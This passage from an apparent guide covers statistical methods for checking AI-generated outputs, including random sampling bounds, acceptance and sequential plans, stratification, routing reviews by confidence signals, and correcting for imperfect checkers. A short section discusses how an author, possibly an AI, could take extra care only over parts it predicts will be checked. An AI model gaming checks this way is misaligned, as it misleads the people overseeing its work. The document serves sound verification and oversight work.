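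Omissions are harder to notice because no passage contains them. A report might correctly state that a drug worked in a trial but leave out that the trial excluded patients over 65. A score based on the share of correct claims can reward omissions, since a short report with 20 safe claims can score 100% when the request needed 40. To catch omissions, the checker can list what the request requires before reading the output, or use a rubric tree, which breaks the requirements into smaller criteria. Each item on the list then becomes a checking unit that fails if the output doesn't cover it.

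## Checking a random sample and calculating the error bound

A checker who can't check every unit can check a random sample and calculate how many errors the whole output could plausibly contain. This works well for putting an upper bound on an error rate, such as the share of false claims in a report, but it can't reliably rule out a single fatal error.

### Drawing the sample

1. Save a fixed copy of the output.
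2. List and number all N units. The result won't cover anything missing from the list, such as an appendix.
3. Choose the sample size k, and write down what will count as an error.
4. Draw k different numbers with a random number generator.
5. Check each of those units fully. If one is too hard to settle, count it as an error, because swapping it for an easier one would make the output look better than it is.
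6. Calculate the bound from the number of errors found.

The checker has to draw the random sample after the output is final. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in audits of cloud computing, a provider who can predict which parts a client will check can cut corners on the rest. An author, human or AI, who can predict the sample could likewise take more care over those parts. If the author later revises the output, the checker has to draw a new sample.

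The checker can also examine units chosen for their importance, but should leave them out of the calculation.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose m of the N units are wrong. There are C(N, k) possible samples of k units, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. Of these samples, C(N − m, k) contain only sound units. Every sample is equally likely, so the chance of drawing at least one bad unit is:

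**detection probability = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)**

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives this formula for spot-checking AI model files. The formula assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sampled units.

With one bad unit, the formula reduces to k ÷ N. If a proof has 400 steps and one fatal error, checking 40 random steps finds the error 10% of the time. A clean result is weak evidence that the proof is correct. If half of all such proofs have one fatal error and the other half have none, finding 40 clean steps lowers the chance that the proof is flawed from 50% to only about 47%.

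Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false, and the checker samples 50. The first false claim has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on down to 941 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 60% chance of missing all the false claims, so the checker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If 100 of the claims were false, a sample of ten would find at least one about 65% of the time.

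The table shows how many of 1,000 units a checker has to sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Bad units among 1,000 | Units to check |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

When the sample is a small part of the output, the number of units to check is about 3N ÷ m. Doubling the length of an output without adding errors therefore roughly doubles the work. Liu and Tsai point out that the sample approaches a full check as the number of bad units falls to one. For the 400-step proof, a 95% chance of finding a single error requires checking 380 steps. A small sample could be enough only if someone first rewrote the proof so that one error affects many places.

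### What a clean sample shows

The checker doesn't know m in advance, so the practical question is how high the error rate could be if the sample turns up nothing. Suppose a share p of the units is wrong and the output is much longer than the sample. The chance that n random units are all sound is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. As p rises, a clean sample becomes less likely. The bound is the value of p at which its probability has fallen to a small number δ, such as 5%:

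**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = δ, so p = 1 − δ<sup>1/n</sup>**

For 95% confidence, this is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credit a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule slightly overstates the bound for small samples. With 20 clean units, it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%.

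The table shows how many units have to be checked, all without an error, to reach a given bound.

| Upper bound on the error rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The table doesn't include the output's length. If 299 random claims are all correct, the bound on the error rate is 1% whether the report has 10,000 claims or a million. But a 10,000-step proof that passes the same check could still have about 100 wrong steps.

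The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure works. If more than 5% of the units are wrong, a random sample of 59 will be error-free less than 5% of the time. The chance that a particular output has an error rate of at most 5% also depends on how common bad outputs are, so it may not be 95%.

When the sample is a large part of the output, the checker can get a tighter bound by using the detection formula to find the largest number of errors, m, that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a clean sample. If 200 of 400 units are checked and all are sound, the checker can be 95% confident that the output has at most four errors, or 1%, while the simpler formula gives 1.5%. Any errors must be in the unchecked half, where four would be 2%. With 59 clean units out of 400, the gain is small, and the bound is 18 errors, or 4.5%. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024)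 collects formulas for this kind of sampling and notes that they are surprisingly hard to find, given how often people need them.

### When the sample contains errors

If a checker finds three false claims among 100, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be well above that. The upper bound is the error rate at which finding three or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance. For x errors among n units, it is the value of p that solves:

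**Σ C(n, i) × p<sup>i</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − i</sup> = δ, summed from i = 0 to x**

With x = 0, this is the same as the clean-sample formula. A spreadsheet can solve it with the function BETA.INV(1 − δ, x + 1, n − x). For 100 sampled units and 95% confidence, the results are:

| Errors found in 100 units | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% |

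These are one-sided bounds, which suit someone who only needs to know how high the error rate could be. To report a range, the checker can allow a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. For three errors in 100, the exact binomial interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

Correcting the three errors in the sample doesn't fix any in the rest of the report. If the report has 1,000 claims, the estimated error rate for the 900 unchecked ones is still 3%, or 27 false claims. The upper bound for the whole report is 75 errors, so up to 72 could remain after the corrections.

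### Sampling one output or a batch

A checker can also draw a random sample of whole outputs from a batch and check each in full. The calculation is the same, but the bound applies to the share of outputs in the batch that contain an error.

| | Claims within one report | Reports within a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 59 of the report's 1,000 claims | 59 of 1,000 reports, each checked in full |
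| Result if all 59 are sound | At most 5% of this report's claims are false | At most 5% of the batch's reports are flawed |
| What remains unknown | Whether an unchecked claim is fatal, and how good other reports are | Which of the unchecked reports are flawed |

Someone deciding whether to rely on one report needs the first kind of sample. The second kind suits someone scoring a model or accepting a large delivery, but it costs much more per unit. *GDPval* estimated that an expert assessment takes 109 minutes and costs $86 on average, so checking 59 deliverables would take 107 hours and cost about $5,100.

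A third option is to check a few claims from each of many reports. This estimates the share of false claims in the batch, which can be very different from the share of reports that contain a false claim. Suppose each report has 50 claims and 1% of all claims are false. If the false claims are scattered at random, about 40% of the reports contain at least one. If they are all in reports where every claim is false, only 1% of the reports contain any.

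Strictly, these bounds cover only the batch that the checker sampled. *Types of Sampling Plans*, from the documentation for the SAS statistics software, calls this Type A sampling, where the sample represents a single, finite batch. Applying the result to next month's outputs also assumes that the same process will produce them. If the developer updates the model or users start asking harder questions, the checker needs a new sample.

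The required sample doesn't grow with the number of outputs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to audit AI services that answer billions of requests a day. In its example, if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of the cheating, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider. If the test detected every case, 29 requests would be enough.

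### When errors cluster

Clustered errors don't affect the bounds above if the checker draws units individually from the whole list. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, explain that all the randomness in this kind of sampling comes from the draw, so the arrangement of the errors doesn't matter.

Checkers often prefer to pick a few sections and check everything in them, because they only have to learn the background of each section once. But this makes them more likely to miss errors that are clustered together. Suppose a report has 50 sections of 20 claims each, and all ten of its false claims are in one section. A checker who draws 60 claims individually at random has a 46% chance of finding at least one false claim. A checker who draws three whole sections at random also reads 60 claims, but has only a 6% chance, because the bad section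 has to be one of the three.

The *design effect* measures how much information is lost by sampling in groups. If the checker examines b units in each group:

**design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ**

**effective sample size = number of units checked ÷ design effect**

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike units in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than units from different groups, and 1 if every group is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

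Suppose a checker examines 300 claims and finds no errors. The table gives the error bounds at 95% confidence for three ways of choosing the claims. The bounds for the grouped samples are approximate.

| How the 300 claims are chosen | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually | Any | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 5 from each of 60 sections | 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | 1.4% |
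| 20 from each of 15 sections | 0.1 | 2.9 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 20 from each of 15 sections | 1 | 20 | 15 | 18% |

Spreading the same number of claims over more sections gives a tighter bound but takes longer. If learning the background of a section takes 30 minutes and checking each claim takes five, checking 20 claims in each of 15 sections takes 32.5 hours, and checking five in each of 60 sections takes 55 hours. If ρ is 0.1, the second plan still gives a larger effective sample per hour, 3.9 claims compared with 3.2.

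The checker needs a value for ρ, but a clean sample can't provide one because it contains no errors to compare. Earlier outputs of the same kind may give a reasonable figure. Without such a figure, the safest choice is to treat each section as a single unit that fails if it contains any error. With 15 clean sections, the upper bound on the share of flawed sections is 18%.

### Acceptance sampling

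Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem when deciding whether to accept a delivery of parts. They use *acceptance sampling*, in which the buyer checks a random sample of n parts and accepts the delivery if the number of defective parts is at most c, the acceptance number.

A plan can go wrong in two ways. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines them using two defect levels that the buyer and the producer choose in advance:

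- The **producer's risk** is the chance of rejecting a batch whose defect level is acceptable.
- The **consumer's risk** is the chance of accepting a batch whose defect level is unacceptable.

According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the usual targets are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. The table compares three plans for a batch of 1,000, where 1% defective is acceptable and 5% is not. The last two plans come from the chapter.

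| Plan | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% defective | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Check 59, accept if none is defective | 54% | 4% |
| Check 134, accept if at most 3 are defective | 97% | 8% |
| Check 88, and sometimes another 88 | 98% | 8% |

The first plan accepts a batch only if a sample of 59 items contains no errors. It protects the buyer well but rejects nearly half of the acceptable batches. If a rejection means redoing weeks of work, the 75 extra checks in the second plan may be worth doing.

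The third plan is a double sampling plan. The checker accepts the batch if the first 88 items include at most one defect and rejects it if they include four or more. If they include two or three, the checker examines another 88 items and accepts the batch if the two samples together include at most four defects. The first sample is often enough to decide, so the checker examines an average of about 106 items for a batch with 1% defective and 113 for one with 5%.

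These plans also work for units within one output when the overall error rate matters more than any single error. A team could accept a 1,000-claim background report if a sample of 134 claims contains no more than three false ones. For the steps of a proof, where any error may invalidate the whole proof, the acceptance number has to be zero.

Some buyers check every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. This puts a ceiling on the residual error rate, averaged over many batches. For a sample of 50 from each batch of 2,000 and an acceptance number of two, *Attribute Sampling Plans* puts the ceiling at about 2.7%. The residual rate is highest when about 4.5% of incoming items are defective, because cleaner batches start with fewer defects and worse ones usually fail and get a full check. At that defect rate, the scheme checks about 815 of every 2,000 items on average, far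 more than the initial 50. The ceiling assumes that the full check finds and fixes every defect.

### Why repeated looks break the bound

A checker who planned to accept an output after 59 clean units may find one error and decide to keep going. The exact upper bound is also 5% for one error in 93 units, two in 124, or three in 153. It seems reasonable to continue to 93 units, accept the output if there are no more errors, and otherwise continue to 124, and so on.

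Each line is valid if the checker chose that sample size in advance. A checker who moves from line to line gives a bad output several chances to pass. The last column shows the chance that a long output with exactly 5% of its units wrong has passed at that line or an earlier one.

| Units checked | Errors allowed | Chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
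| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

After four looks, the risk of wrongly passing the output is more than double the intended 5%, and more looks would raise it further. The same problem arises if the checker recalculates the bound after every unit and stops as soon as it is acceptable.

When the acceptance number is zero, a checker can safely stop and reject at the first error, because checking the remaining units couldn't change the verdict.

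### Sequential testing

A checker who wants to be able to accept or reject an output early can use sequential sampling. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan in which the checker sets the risk of each wrong choice in advance, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions.

Suppose an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The checker checks the units in random order and keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the results so far would be at the two error rates.

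1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After a sound unit, multiply the score by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.
3. After a bad unit, multiply it by 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5.
4. Accept if the score falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105.
5. Reject if it rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.
6. Otherwise, check the next unit.

The checker accepts the output after 55 units with no errors, 95 with one error, or 135 with two. The checker rejects it if the second error comes within the first nine units or the third within the first 49.

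This test needs about 81 units on average if the true error rate is 1% and 58 if it is 5%, compared with 134 for the fixed plan with similar risks. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error risks needs fewer units on average at either rate.

The saving is smaller when the true rate lies between the two. At about 2.5%, the average sample is roughly 98 units, and some checks need well over 134. The ISO standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) therefore sets a maximum sample size before inspection starts and adjusts the plan so that this limit doesn't distort the risks. For very good batches, it puts the largest saving over a single sample at 85%, compared with 37% for double sampling.

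The standard also lists some drawbacks of sequential plans: inspectors misunderstand the rules more easily, and managers can't schedule the work precisely because nobody knows in advance how long it will take. ISO recommends these plans only where checking an item is expensive compared with the overheads, as it usually is for long AI outputs. It also forbids switching plans partway through, because letting the results influence the choice of rule can drastically change the risks.

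Wald's test gives a verdict, but some checkers want an error bound they can update after every unit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas provide one, called a *confidence sequence*. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the checker can stop at any time and report the latest interval.

To construct a 95% interval, the checker must assign a starting probability to each possible number of bad units in the output before seeing any results. After each check, the checker updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. The interval includes every number whose starting probability is less than 20 times its current probability. The guarantee holds even if the starting probabilities are badly wrong, although the intervals will be wider.

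This flexibility requires some extra checking. For a very long output, a checker who commits in advance to looking at the results only once needs 59 error-free units to bound the error rate at 5%. With the flexibility, the checker needs 158 if they start by treating all error rates as equally likely, or 77 if their starting probabilities favour low error rates, with an average rate of about 2%.

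## Deciding which parts to check first

Checking a uniform random sample of an output gives a bound on its error rate, but most of the checks go to the most common kinds of item. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, made up of 700 routine citations, 250 summaries of what sources found, and 50 calculated figures. A random sample of 100 claims will include only about five of the figures, even if the figures are the most likely to be wrong.

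A checker who knows where errors tend to occur, or which would matter most, can do better. How to use that knowledge depends on whether the aim is to measure the error rate or to fix as many errors as possible.

### Sampling within strata

To measure an error rate, the checker can sort the units into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. This is *stratified sampling*. The simplest version gives each stratum a share of the checks in proportion to its size. *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes variability into account:

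**checks in a stratum ∝ number of units × standard deviation within the stratum**

For units that are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate. It is zero if every unit is right or every unit is wrong, in which case one check would reveal the rest. The table applies the rule to the report, with a budget of 100 checks and error rates guessed from earlier reports.

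| Stratum | Claims | Guessed error rate | Standard deviation | Claims × standard deviation | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine citations | 700 | 1% | 0.10 | 70 | 41 |
| Summaries of sources | 250 | 10% | 0.30 | 75 | 45 |
| Calculated figures | 50 | 30% | 0.46 | 23 | 14 |

Suppose the checker finds one wrong citation, four wrong summaries and four wrong figures. Nine errors in 100 checks suggests an error rate of 9%, but this is too high, because the sample contains more than its share of risky claims. To correct for this, the checker weights each error by the inverse of its selection probability:

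**estimated number of errors = sum of (1 ÷ selection probability) over the errors found**

Each citation had a 41 in 700 chance of being selected, so a wrong one counts as about 17 errors. A wrong summary counts as 5.6 and a wrong figure as 3.6. The total is about 54 errors, or 5.4% of the claims.

The weights keep the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples the checker could have drawn. A unit with a 5% chance of selection appears in one sample in 20 and counts 20 times when it does, so on average it counts once. This works for any probabilities above zero. But very small probabilities make the estimate erratic, because one error in a unit with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the total.

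If the guessed rates are right, the standard error of this estimate is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a uniform sample of 100. A uniform sample would need about 157 checks to be as precise.

Bad guesses about variability can cancel the gain. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already judged. They sorted each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score, then used the scores to predict which strata would vary most. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error of the estimate for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were so close to perfect that the method cut the number of checks there from 25 to five, but people had rejected 23% of the stratum's answers.

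Liu and colleagues recommend starting by grouping items by score and sampling from each group in proportion to its size, which doesn't require guessing how much results vary within each group. In their eight tests on human preferences, sampling without these groups gave squared errors 7% to 62% higher.

Giving every stratum the same number of checks is usually a mistake. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when the checks were split equally among strata and 2.5 when they were split in proportion to stratum size. A simple random sample of 200 would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying helped only slightly even with proportional allocation.

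### Sampling in proportion to importance

Financial auditors often care more about how much money is wrong than how many entries are wrong. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they select individual dollars and check the entries that contain them, so an entry's chance of selection is proportional to its dollar amount.

Suppose an AI-written budget has entries totalling $10 million, and the auditor can make about 50 checks. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first $200,000, then every 200,000th dollar after it, and checks the entries that contain those dollars. Any entry of $200,000 or more is certain to be selected, while a $10,000 entry has a 5% chance. If that $10,000 entry is selected and is $1,000 too high, it counts as $20,000 of overstatement, by the same inverse weighting as before. If all the selected entries are correct, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the total overstatement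 is at most about $600,000.

The method is weak at finding understatements. If the budget records a $500,000 cost as $5,000, the entry has only a 2.5% chance of being selected, and a cost missing from the budget has no chance.

For other outputs, the checker has to choose a measure of importance, such as the number of later results that depend on a lemma. When the aim is to fix errors, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer could correct the error and how much the review would cost. For example, a demand forecast with a 2% chance of a $1 million mistake has an expected loss of $20,000. A one-hour check that would catch the mistake saves about $330 per minute on average. Checking a background date with a 20% chance of a $100 mistake takes five minutes and saves an average of $4 per minute. The checker should therefore start with the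 forecast, even though the date is ten times as likely to be wrong.

### Routing by a cheap signal

When a batch is too large to sort by hand, a program can rank the outputs by a signal that is easy to compute and send the most doubtful ones to a person. Common signals are the model's stated confidence and an AI checker's score. The signal needs to rank wrong outputs as more doubtful than sound ones, but it doesn't have to be accurate as a probability. In a test by Choi and colleagues on questions with images, all eight models were overconfident, one of them by almost 60 percentage points. A reviewer can still use overconfident scores to decide what to check first, but not to estimate how many outputs are wrong.

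Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how much routing helps when people can review only 5% of answers. Three small open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. One signal was the probability that the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct". The other came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. For either signal, this identity gives the error rate that remains:

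**error rate among unreviewed answers = original error rate × (1 − share of errors found) ÷ (1 − share of answers reviewed)**

Gemma 3 12B gave wrong answers to 6.1% of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest "yes" probabilities found 26% of the errors and left 4.7% of the unreviewed answers wrong. Using the probe to choose the 5% found 49% of the errors and left 3.3% of the unreviewed answers wrong. If the 5% had been chosen at random, about 6.1% of the unreviewed answers would have been wrong.

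The identity also shows how much a better signal is worth:

**reduction in error rate = original error rate × extra share of errors found ÷ (1 − share of answers reviewed)**

The table shows three of the six recorded results comparing the probe with the "yes" probability. MATH is a set of harder, competition-level problems.

| Model and problems | Original error rate | Extra share of errors found | Reduction among unreviewed answers |
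|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 22.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 10.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |

In the last row, nearly every answer the probe selected was wrong, so no other signal could have done much better. But about 47% of the unreviewed answers were still wrong, because half the answers had errors and people could review only one in 20. In a case like this, the checker needs a larger review budget or a better model, not a better ranking.

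A signal should be tested at the review budget it will be used with. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the probe and the "yes" probability ranked the whole set of answers about equally well, but reviewing 5% of the answers found 40% of the errors with the probe and 31% with the "yes" probability. A signal should also be retested when the work changes. When Gulati and Wunder trained probes on one set of problems and used them on the other, the "yes" probability ranked answers better than the probes did in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

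*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to decide which of an AI checker's verdicts to accept, with a guarantee on the error rate. The method uses expert-graded examples to find a confidence threshold above which, with high probability, the checker's error rate stays below a chosen limit. When its confidence is below the threshold, the checker searches the web. If it is still uncertain, it declines to give a verdict and the output goes to a person. The guarantee depends on new outputs resembling the graded examples.

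### Combining machine grades with expert grades

Cheap grades can also make an estimate more precise. In *prediction-powered inference*, an AI checker grades a large number of outputs, and experts grade a small random sample to measure the checker's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method. For an average, such as a pass rate, the formula is the same as one that survey statisticians already used:

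**estimate = average machine grade on N outputs + average of (expert grade − machine grade) on n other outputs**

Suppose an AI checker passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade another 200 from the same batch and pass 140, while the AI checker passes 156. The AI checker's pass rate on those 200 is eight percentage points too high, so the estimated pass rate for the 10,000 is 80% minus 8 points, or 72%.

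The 95% margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(variance of (expert − machine) ÷ n + variance of machine grades ÷ N)**

If the experts and the AI checker disagree on 24 of the 200 outputs, the combined method has a margin of error of 4.7 points. With the expert grades alone, the margin would be 6.4 points, and the experts would have to grade about 360 outputs to bring it down to 4.7.

With plenty of machine grades, the method saves expert work when the difference between the two grades varies less than the expert grades do. On a numerical scale, an AI checker that always grades ten points too high does no harm, because the correction removes a constant bias. Disagreements that vary from item to item do more damage. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time in chatbot comparisons. If people preferred each chatbot about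 equally often and there were no ties, that much disagreement would make the method less precise than using the human grades alone.

Later versions of the method multiply the machine grades by a weight between 0 and 1, so that poor grades have less influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. With the best possible weight and unlimited machine grades, the saving depends on the correlation ρ between expert and machine grades:

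**expert grades needed = number needed without machine grades × (1 − ρ²)**

If machine grades have a correlation of 0.5 with expert grades, using them reduces the number of expert grades needed by 25%. Halving the number takes a correlation of about 0.7. In practice, though, the checker often has to estimate the best weight for the machine grades from the same few expert grades. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this can make the result less accurate than ignoring the machine grades. For normally distributed grades, the machine grades help only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of expert grades. This threshold is 0.2 with 27 expert grades and 0.1 with 102.

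The strongest models are the hardest to evaluate this way. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the AI checker is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half. Choi and colleagues tested a related correction on 56 pairings of a model with an AI checker. It needed fewer expert grades than a plain random sample in only six of them, and the best result came from GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but a checker that accepted every answer would have done almost as well, because GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the checker would have taken four times as many expert grades as using no checker.

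Experts can also focus on the outputs where the machine grade is least certain. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combine routing with inverse weighting: they give each output its own probability of an expert grade and divide the correction by that probability. In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, with a larger AI model as the "expert", the method reached a typical error of five percentage points on about 40% of the usual budget. Most of the saving came from using cheap grades at all. Choosing which outputs to send to the expert added little, because the cheap grader's uncertainty varied little between outputs.

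### Keeping a random share

A checker who only wants to fix errors in the 1,000-claim report might check all 50 figures and 50 of the summaries. If the guessed rates are right, this finds about 20 errors, compared with nine for the stratified sample and five for a uniform one. But the checker can't put a bound on the error rate among the 700 citations, because they checked none of them. Without the guesses, they know only that the report originally had between 20 errors, if every unchecked claim is right, and 920, if every unchecked claim is wrong.

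The checker can fix this by using some of the available checks on a random sample of everything the targeted checks leave out. Suppose the checker examines the 50 figures and 50 random claims from the other 950. This should find about 17 errors, so sampling causes the checker to miss few corrections. If two of the 50 random claims are wrong, the checker can be 95% confident that the error rate among the 950 is at most about 12%. That bound is loose, and lowering it to 5% would take at least 59 random checks, even if none of them found an error.

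The random share also shows whether the routing signal still works. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an AI checker's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so rates measured on one agent's work may not hold for another's. It recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, though the paper doesn't report a test of the full procedure on real agent evaluations.

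### When the producer can predict the checks

The checker draws the sample only after the output is final, so that the producer can't take more care over the parts that will be checked. Predictable checks can cause uneven quality even without intent to deceive. If training rewards a model only for the parts that graders look at, it puts no direct pressure on the quality of the other parts. The checker can announce the selection probabilities in advance, as long as nobody can predict which parts will be selected.

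The same concern applies to routing, since Gulati and Wunder assume that nobody manipulates the answers or the scores. Where that assumption is doubtful, more of the budget should go to random checks that don't depend on the scores.

Inspection theory, a branch of game theory with roots in arms control, treats checking as a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a producer who might cut corners. In its simplest form, cutting a corner doesn't pay if:

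**detection probability × loss if caught > gain from cutting the corner**

If skipping a step saves two hours and getting caught means 40 hours of rework, skipping it loses time on average whenever the chance of detection is above 5%. If the checker recognises only 70% of such faults, the chance of selecting that part has to be above about 7%. A larger loss can make up for fewer checks, but no loss deters anyone from skipping steps in a part that has no chance of being checked.

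The theory also explains why checks should stay random and never stop. A fixed schedule encourages care only in the parts due to be checked. If the checker stops after a run of clean results, the producer again has an incentive to cut corners. Deterrence works only on faults the producer could have avoided, so a producer with a strong incentive to be careful will still make honest mistakes.

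## Allowing for checkers who miss errors

The sampling bounds so far assume that a checker who looks at a faulty unit always recognises the fault. In practice, checkers miss some faults, reject some sound units, and sometimes work from an incorrect answer key. We can allow for these mistakes if we have even rough figures for how often they happen.

### How misses loosen the bound

A checker's *sensitivity*, written s, is the share of real errors that the checker recognises when looking at the units that contain them. If a share p of the units is wrong, a randomly chosen unit leads to a reported error with probability p × s. A clean sample therefore puts a bound on p × s, and dividing by s gives the bound on p:

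**upper bound on the error rate = upper bound for a perfect checker ÷ s**

If a perfect checker finds no errors in 299 units, the error rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound rises to about 1.7% if the checker recognises only 60% of errors.

| Sensitivity | Bound from 299 clean units | Clean units needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 498 |
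| 40% | 2.5% | 748 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |

Dividing by the checker's sensitivity also works when the sample contains errors. If a checker with 60% sensitivity finds three errors in 100 units, the best estimate of the error rate is 5% instead of 3%, and the upper bound is 12.7% instead of 7.6%.

A larger sample can make up for missed errors when the aim is to estimate an error rate, but even checking every unit can't rule out a single fatal error. Suppose again that half of all 400-step proofs have one fatal error and the rest have none. If a reader with 60% sensitivity checks every step of one proof and finds nothing, the chance that the proof is flawed falls from 50% to 29%, and there are no more steps to sample. If a second reader with the same sensitivity, whose misses are independent of the first reader's, also finds nothing, the chance falls to 14%.

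### Correcting for false alarms as well

Checkers also flag units that are sound. If f is the share of sound units that a checker flags, the flagged units are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

**share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

**p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)**

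Suppose a checker flags 70% of wrong units and 10% of sound ones, and flags 26 units (13%) in a sample of 200. The estimated share of wrong units is then p = (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%. The sample would contain ten wrong units, seven of them flagged, and 190 sound units, 19 of them flagged.

| Units flagged out of 200 | Share flagged | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 34% | 40% |
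| 40 | 20% | 17% |
| 26 | 13% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | −3% |

The uncorrected figure is too low when errors are common, because misses outnumber false alarms, and too high when errors are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses. A true error rate can't be negative, but the calculation can give a negative result, as in the last row, if the sample happened to contain fewer false alarms than usual or if the checker's true false alarm rate is below 10%.

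The correction is unstable when most of the flags are false alarms. In the 5% example, the standard error is 4 percentage points even if s and f are known exactly. If f was estimated from a test on 100 sound units, the standard error rises to about 6 points. Moving f from 10% to 12% lowers the estimate from 5% to 1.7%, and moving it to 8% raises the estimate to 8.1%.

A checker who can barely tell good units from bad ones causes a similar problem. If s is 50% and f is 40%, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any sampling error by ten. If s and f are equal, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

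Often the best remedy is to recheck the flagged units. If a careful recheck of all 26 confirms seven errors, the false alarms can be excluded. The estimate is still 5% (7 ÷ 200 ÷ 0.7), but its standard error falls from 4 points to 1.9.

Even a good correction may not settle which of two similar models is better. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI agents fix software bugs and tests check whether each fix works. The scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the tests' errors. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did.

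### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

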